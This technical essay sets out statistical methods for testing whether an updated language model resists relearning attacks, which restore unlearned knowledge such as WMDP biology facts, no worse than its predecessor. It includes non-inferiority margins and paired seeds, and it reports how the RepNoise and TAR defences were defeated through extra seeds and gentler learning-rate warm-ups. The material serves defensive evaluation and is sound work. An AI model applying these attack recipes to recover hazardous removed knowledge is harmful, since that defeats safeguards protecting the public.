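For p = 5 percent and n = 40, the probability of finding a working attack is 87 percent. If an update narrows the working range to 2 percent, the probability falls to 55 percent. An equal search may then find a working attack on A and none on B, although the two are equally vulnerable to someone who knows where to look. B is harder to attack for someone limited to 40 trials, but it may not be for someone who has downloaded the weights and can keep trying for years.

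### The cost of picking the best trial

Luck helps to decide which of many trials scores highest, as it does when a developer releases the best-scoring of ten updates, so the top score tends to be too high. Suppose n settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors with standard error s. On average, the best score then exceeds the true value by this much:

| Trials | Average excess of the best score |
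| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s |
| 20 | 1.87 s |
| 40 | 2.16 s |

With 157 evaluation questions and accuracy near one half, the standard error s is about 4 percentage points. If errors were independent across trials, the best of 40 would look almost 9 points too strong. The real excess is smaller because all trials use the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the excess would be about 6 points.

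If A and B get the same number of trials, most of this inflation cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel if the tester compares A's score under one old recipe with B's best score out of 40, or if the limit on lost general ability removes more trials from one version than the other. For example, if 30 of A's trials stay within the limit but only 8 of B's do, and the errors are independent, A's best score is inflated by about 2.5 points more than B's, which could hide a real worsening in B.

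TamperBench picks the best trial by the same harmfulness score that it reports, which biases the reported score upward. This bias is unimportant next to a rise from near zero to 0.85, but it matters more for small differences, such as the one between the worst-case scores of 0.85 for Qwen3-4B and 0.89 for its base version. Running the same number of trials on each model should cancel much of it.

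To avoid overstating the attack, the tester should choose the settings on one set of facts and report the result on another. This requires splitting the removed facts into separate attack, selection and evaluation sets. The 785 questions in WMDP-Deduped would give 471 for the attack and 157 for each of the other two. After choosing a setting, the tester should train again with new seeds, because the best trial may also have had a lucky training run. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that a full search may overstate a single attack, and they also report results for settings chosen on a validation split.

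The setting that scores best on the selection set won't always be the best one. Its score on the evaluation set will therefore fall somewhat short of the real maximum on average, so the tester should describe it as the score of the best attack found.

### A two-stage protocol

The matched test is cheap and can fail a bad successor early, but its passes are unreliable. It therefore makes sense to run it first and to search only if B passes. No published study seems to have used this procedure on a model and its successor, so the numbers of trials below are suggestions:

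1. Before any attack, fix the three sets of facts, the unit of budget, the range of settings, the number of trials, the limit on lost general ability and the margin.
2. Run the matched comparison with five seeds, using the recipe that recovered most from A when the developer approved it. If B is worse by more than the margin, B fails and the test can stop.
3. If B passes, draw 20 settings at random from the range and add A's old recipe. Run all 21 on both versions and score them on the selection set.
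4. Discard the runs that exceeded the limit on lost general ability. For each version, repeat the three best settings with two new seeds each, and choose the setting with the highest average.
5. Attack each version with its own chosen setting and five further seeds. Score these runs on the evaluation set and compare the averages.

The first stage takes 10 runs and the second takes 42 + 12 + 10 = 64. The random list gives both versions the same trials. An adaptive program such as Optuna would probably find strong settings sooner, but it would try different settings on each version, which would make a poor search on one of them harder to notice.

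*Learning What to Forget* (2026), which tunes unlearning methods, advises against choosing the learning rate from short runs, because one pass through the data does not reliably show which rate is best for a longer run. It tunes the other settings in short runs with the learning rate held fixed, then uses five full-length trials per method to tune the learning rate alone. A tester with a small budget could tune an attack the same way.

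The early stop in step 2 relies on the old recipe being the best one for attacking A. If the tester inherited the recipe from another project, A's maximum might be much higher than anyone has measured, and B could fail the matched test but pass the tuned one. In that case, the second stage is worth running even after B fails the matched test.

Successor C shows what the second stage adds. With a margin of 3 points, C easily passes the matched comparison at 10⁻⁵. If the random list includes a rate near 5 × 10⁻⁵, the best attack found on C recovers 5 points more than the best found on A, so C fails. The developer should publish both differences, because C is still harder to attack for someone who knows only the old recipe.

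The tester can then teach both versions unrelated facts at each of the two learning rates. If C also learns these much better at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the update probably shifted the best learning rate for every subject. If it doesn't, the removed knowledge has probably become easier to recover. Either way, the setting that worked on C is worth trying on the next successor, along with A's recipe.

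## Seed variance and deciding whether the successor is worse

A relearning attack can fail on a model and then succeed on the same model when only the order of the training examples has changed. A tester who attacks each version only once could mistake a lucky order for an effect of the update. To decide whether the successor is worse, the tester needs repeated runs and a limit, set beforehand, on how much worse it may be.

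### Defences that failed on another seed

The clearest evidence comes from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the attacks that RepNoise and TAR had both reportedly survived, using the published models protected by those defences.

The original RepNoise test had no randomness because the code left the attack examples in a fixed order and the model always picked the most likely word. Each low harmfulness score therefore came from a single run. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they turned shuffling off. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model about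 as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR is more relevant here because it is supposed to stop unlearned biology knowledge from coming back. Before any attack, the protected model answered about 25 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps recovered nothing and that a third reached about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of all three exceeded 60 percent, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The originally reported numbers were correct and again lay within the new range, but each was a single draw from a wide spread.

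Zhang's MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), likewise found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the defences' own training code with a widely used library. The attacks generally became more consistent, and RepNoise offered no more protection than no defence. One attack on TAR had raised the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant, and its results varied widely between seeds. The attack worked far more reliably when the learning rate rose over 100 steps and then gradually fell.

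The reason seems to be that the attack on TAR produced very large gradients in its first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model. If so, some attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the knowledge was gone. A slower start keeps the early steps small. If B's results vary much more between seeds than A's, the tester should look for the same instability, because an attacker may find a recipe that avoids it.

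More seeds would not have exposed every weakness. Qi and colleagues tested an early TAR model by putting the WMDP questions into the model's chat format and having people or GPT-4o read its written answers. Accuracy rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent without any attack. The original test used the same prompt format for every seed, so adding seeds would not have revealed this increase.

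Rosati and colleagues had already noticed that RepNoise was very sensitive to the seed. In an appendix, they report that with seed 17 the defence withstood three epochs of attack at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, while with seed 7 it failed after one epoch at the same rate. They used seed 42 for their main results and gave no averages over seeds because of this sensitivity. The seeds appear to be those used to train the defence, not to run the attack, since they complain that the sensitivity makes good defences harder to find.

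The update that produces B also has a seed. Repeating the update with the same data and a new seed produces a different B, which may resist relearning better or worse than the first. Repeated attacks on one B can't measure this variation. That doesn't matter when deciding whether to release that particular B, but showing that the update data are safe to train on would require training several Bs and attacking each of them.

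Researchers still often run the relearning attack only once, even when they repeat their other experiments. *BLADE* reports means and standard deviations over five seeds for its main results, but uses only one seed for relearning, in six settings (each combination of two model sizes and three forget-set sizes). Relearning lowered the combined score by an average of 69 percent for BLADE and 61 percent for a rival method, PDU. Six settings are reasonable evidence that both methods are vulnerable, but with one seed we can't tell how much either result would change with another, so the 8-point gap is weak grounds for ranking them. BLADE's main scores vary little between seeds, but they were measured before the attack, and the RepNoise and TAR results suggest that scores can vary much more after it.

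### What pairing can gain

If a data order that helps the attack on A also helps it on B, subtracting one score from the other within a paired run removes that shared effect.

To see how much this helps, let a be the distance of A's score in one run from A's average over all possible seeds, and let b be the same for B. The difference between the two scores then lies b − a from its own average. Squaring gives

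(b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The variance is the average of such a square, so averaging each term gives

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive if seeds that produce high scores on A also tend to produce high scores on B.

Suppose the tester has decided in advance to compare accuracy at step 100 and gets these invented scores, in percent:

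| Seed | A | B | B − A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| 2 | 41 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 61 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| 5 | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| Mean | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| Variance | 32.5 | 36.5 | 1.0 |

The covariance is 34, and 32.5 + 36.5 − 2 × 34 = 1.0, which matches the variance of the differences. A 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference is

paired: 5 ± 2.776 × √(1.0 / 5) ≈ 5 ± 1.2

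unpaired: 5 ± 2.306 × √(32.5 / 5 + 36.5 / 5) ≈ 5 ± 8.6

The multipliers come from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the small number of runs. With pairing, the interval runs from 3.8 to 6.2 points, so B is clearly worse. Without pairing, the same ten runs give an interval from −3.6 to 13.6 points, so B might even be better than A.

These scores are unusually favourable to pairing. The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, and real attacks may come nowhere near that. If A and B keep the same variances but the correlation is lower, the paired interval widens quickly:

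| Correlation between A and B | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | ± 1.2 | ± 8.6 |
| 0.8 | ± 4.6 | ± 8.6 |
| 0.5 | ± 7.3 | ± 8.6 |
| 0.3 | ± 8.6 | ± 8.6 |
| 0 | ± 10.3 | ± 8.6 |

If the two runs diverge so far that the shared seed no longer matters, pairing doesn't help. It makes the interval wider, because five differences give a less reliable estimate of the spread than ten separate scores.

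Nobody seems to have published this correlation for relearning attacks on a model and its successor. It is probably higher after a light update than after a heavy one, but Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances can make training runs diverge, so the tester shouldn't assume it is high. Sharing the seeds takes no extra compute, so the tester should do it anyway. The tester should choose between the paired and unpaired calculations before the main test, perhaps after a pilot on another unlearned model and an updated copy of it. Calculating both and reporting the narrower interval would overstate the certainty.

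### Errors that more seeds cannot remove

The interval of ± 1.2 points covers only variation between seeds. It applies to the comparison of B with A on these particular evaluation questions, whereas a developer usually wants to know how the models compare on all the removed facts that the questions represent.

With 157 questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. Some of this error cancels in the comparison because A and B answer the same questions, but some remains because an update may restore some facts and not others. To estimate the remaining error, the tester can average each version's results on each question over the five seeds, subtract A's average from B's, and measure how much these differences vary across questions.

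If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error of the mean is 30 / √157 ≈ 2.4 points. The seeds add a standard error of only 0.45, and the two combine to

√(2.4² + 0.45²) ≈ 2.4

The interval for the removed facts in general then runs from about 0.2 to 9.8 points. Hundreds of extra seeds would barely narrow it, while four times as many questions would halve it. (If several questions concern the same episode or person, the tester should treat each such group as one unit, because their results tend to move together.)

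Hardware adds another kind of error, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order. These errors are separate in every run, so pairing can't cancel them. If h is the standard deviation of the score over repeats of one identical attack, and is similar for both versions, then

Var(B − A) ≥ 2h²

With h at 3 points, the differences have a standard deviation of at least 4.2 points, and a paired interval from five seeds will typically be no narrower than ± 5.3 points. The tester can often make the software give identical results on every run, which makes a run easier to check, but an attacker's run can still differ from the tester's. The RepNoise test was perfectly repeatable, yet shuffling the data order overturned its result.

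### Counting seeds instead of averaging them

With few runs, the t distribution is reliable only if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to check this. Relearning results may be far from bell-shaped if an attack either recovers most of the knowledge or breaks the model.

A sign test avoids this assumption by counting the seeds on which B did worse. If neither version is more vulnerable, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all n seeds agree, in either direction, is

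2 × (1/2)ⁿ

With five seeds, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test can produce is 0.0625, so the result can't fall below the customary 0.05 even if the successor does 40 points worse on every seed. With six seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. A one-sided test can reach 0.031 with five seeds, but the tester has to choose the direction before seeing the results.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, used a one-sided version with a margin. They audited 263 checkpoints (saved models) from published work on unlearning in image classifiers. These classifiers store running averages of their internal signals alongside the trained weights. Shen and Li recomputed the averages from retained images, kept the trained weights fixed, and measured how much the published accuracies changed.

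They repeated this with ten random draws of pictures for 221 of the checkpoints, and counted a checkpoint as displaced only if its accuracy rose by more than 1.2 percentage points in all ten. If a checkpoint's typical change were exactly 1.2 points, it would pass this test with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Forty-seven checkpoints passed for accuracy on the forgotten pictures.

The audit included no relearning attack, and most language models don't store averages of this kind, so its results are not evidence about relearning in language models. The ten draws also measured randomness in the recomputation, not in training. But a tester can apply the same rule to paired attack runs by counting how many differences exceed the margin.

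Shen and Li tested many checkpoints at once. Among 221 tests, a few p-values of 0.0039, the lowest that eight draws allow, could easily occur by chance. Their correction for this required ten draws, and the strictest common correction would have required thirteen. A developer who removed 20 subjects and tests each one separately has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the strictest correction, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which requires at least nine seeds per subject in a one-sided test.

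They also found that, for one unlearning method, the average change was close enough to zero to count as no change, yet 8 of its 45 checkpoints were displaced. So a developer who has shown that a kind of update is harmless on average still needs to test each successor before releasing it.

### The average run and the worst run

Suppose the tester attacks a successor D with the same five seeds as A, and the attacks recover 38, 40, 41, 39 and 72 percent. The average is 46 percent, 2 points below A's, but the most successful attack recovers 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for A.

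Qi and colleagues distinguish an average-case safety problem, in which an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case security problem, in which someone tries to remove it. A customer who fine-tunes once for an innocent purpose will probably recover less from D than from A. But an attacker can run the attack five times, test each copy on a few removed facts they already know, and keep the best one. This makes D the more dangerous version if the weights are public.

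Averaging over attack settings can hide failures in the same way. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, both adapter attacks got past the defence, but they were only two of the 28 attacks in the average.

The highest score alone is a poor basis for a verdict. It depends on a single run and tends to rise with the number of runs, just as it does with the number of attack settings searched. A low maximum over a few runs is also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Five failures in a row can't rule out an attack that works two times in five, because that would happen with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Ruling out an attack that works one time in twenty, at 95 percent confidence, would take 59 failures in a row.

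It seems sensible to base the formal decision on the mean and publish each version's highest score beside it. If one run on B recovers far more than any run on A, as happened with D, the tester should find out what was different about that run before anyone releases B. A longer warm-up or another data order may make such high recovery the normal result, which would settle the question in far fewer runs than trying 59 more seeds.

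### Pass, fail or undecided

If B is worse, we still have to decide whether the difference is small enough to accept. Medical researchers face the same question when they compare a cheaper or gentler drug with an established one. They decide in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, then use a non-inferiority test to check whether the real loss is smaller.

For the paired comparison, let Δ be the true difference in recovered accuracy, B minus A, and let M be the margin. The test starts from the assumption that B is unacceptable:

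H₀: Δ ≥ M

H₁: Δ < M

The developer has to provide enough evidence to reject H₀. In terms of the 95 percent interval, the rules are:

- B passes if the whole interval lies below M.
- B fails if the whole interval lies above M.
- The result is undecided if the interval contains M.

Applied to the five-seed example, in which B was 5 points worse on average, they give:

| Margin | Paired, these questions (3.8 to 6.2) | Unpaired, these questions (−3.6 to 13.6) | Paired, removed facts in general (0.2 to 9.8) |
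| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | Fail | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5 points | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 points | Pass | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10 points | Pass | Undecided | Pass |

The same procedure works for the other summaries of a relearning curve, as long as the margin is in the summary's units and the comparison runs in the right direction. For steps to recovery, B is worse if it takes fewer steps.

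A simpler rule, approving B if it doesn't differ significantly from A, would reward weak tests, because a developer could improve the chance of approval by running fewer attacks. If the tester in the example had stopped after the first two seeds, with differences of 5 and 4 points, the paired interval would run from −1.9 to 10.9. Because that interval includes zero, B would be approved, even though the results from all five seeds show that it is clearly worse.

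The rule can also reject an acceptable successor. If the margin agreed on beforehand is 8 points, B in the example passes even though it is significantly worse than A, because the loss is smaller than the margin.

A weak non-inferiority test works against the developer, since a wide interval rarely lies entirely below the margin. Suppose B is no worse than A and the margin is 3 points. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, the developer needs about 13 paired runs if the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, and about 44 if it is 6, so five seeds will often be too few. These numbers cover only the error from seeds.

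Some tests are too imprecise to pass any method, even one that shows no change. Shen and Li compared average changes with a band of 1.2 points on either side of zero and labelled a method "unresolved" if its interval was too wide to decide. One method's average change was about 2.5 points, but its data had only three independent clusters, and the interval extended about 2.6 points either way. When they replaced the real average with an artificial change of exactly zero, the result was still "unresolved", so they withdrew their earlier verdict on the method.

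A tester can run the same check before attacking B. A comparison of two sets of attacks on A with different seeds should pass with the planned number of runs, because the true difference is zero. The tester has to use the unpaired calculation here, which makes the check harder to pass if the plan relies on pairing. Adding twice the margin to one set of scores should produce a fail. If both comparisons are undecided, the test needs more seeds, more questions or a less erratic attack.

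An undecided result shouldn't count as a pass, because the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss. The developer can collect more data, but adding one seed at a time until B passes makes it too likely that B will pass by chance. One solution is to plan two stages from the start, for example with 10 and then 30 seeds, and to use a 97.5 percent interval at each.

### Who sets the margin

There is no standard margin for relearning, and one can't be derived from the statistics alone. The choice of margin depends on how much harm the extra recovered knowledge could do. Recovering five more answers out of a hundred may be tolerable for trivia from a novel but not for steps in making a pathogen, where a single answer could be the one an attacker lacks.

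Shen and Li set their 1.2-point margin equal to the typical spread between seeds in the published results they were auditing. That suits their purpose of finding changes that a reader of the published tables would notice, but it would be a bad rule for approving a successor. If an attack on TAR varies by 20 points between seeds, the margin would also be 20 points, so the least reliable test would have the most lenient standard.

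A better starting point for the margin is the protection that unlearning achieved. Drug trials often require a new drug to keep a fixed share of the old one's benefit. Suppose that, after the attack, the original model answers 72 percent of the evaluation questions correctly and A answers 44 percent. Unlearning then still lowers accuracy by 28 points. If B must keep at least nine tenths of that reduction, the margin is 2.8 points.

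The developer knows the model best but gains from a generous margin. A regulator or an outside safety institute would be a better choice for dangerous knowledge. For personal data or copyrighted text, the people who asked for the removal have a claim to be consulted. Whoever sets the margin should publish it and the reason for it before the first attack.

They should also publish what the test covers. Qi and colleagues point to how safes are rated. One common rating means that a safe withstood an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a pass in a paired comparison applies to one attack, or one search for attacks, of a stated length.

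### Small losses over many updates

A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can lose most of the protection without failing a test. Suppose the margin is 2.8 points and each update makes the model 1.5 points worse. With an interval of ± 1.2, the typical result is 0.3 to 2.7, which passes because the whole interval is below the margin. After six updates, the attack recovers 53 percent instead of 44. After eighteen, or a year and a half of monthly releases, it recovers 71 percent, 1 point less than it gets from the original model. Medical statisticians call the same problem "biocreep". A series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can end with one that works no better than a placebo.

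The remedy is to compare every successor with the first version that passed the removal test. In the example, the first update typically gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.7 and passes. The second has lost 3 points in total, and its interval is 1.8 to 4.2, so the result is undecided. The third has lost 4.5 points and fails, with an interval of 3.3 to 5.7. Comparing a successor with its immediate predecessor still helps find which update did the damage, but that comparison shouldn't determine whether the developer may release the model.

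For this to work, the developer has to keep the weights of the first tested version and attack them again with fresh seeds at each release. Reusing the old scores would save half the runs, but if the five original attacks on A happened to recover more than usual, every later successor would be compared with a baseline that is too lenient. Attacking A again also keeps the developer from mistaking a change in hardware or software for a change in the model.

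The first tested version may not be the same for every removed fact. If the developer removes a novel in version 1 and a person's private details in version 4, version 1 is the baseline for the novel and version 4 is the baseline for the private details. The tester then needs to compare a successor with each baseline separately, and the successor should pass both comparisons.

If the first version is no longer available, or the current one has changed too much for the same attack to make sense on both, the developer can add up the differences measured at each update. If the errors are independent, four updates of 1.5 ± 1.2 points each add up to 6 ± 2.4, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of updates. The whole interval is above a margin of 2.8 points, so the latest version fails, even though it passed the comparison with its predecessor.
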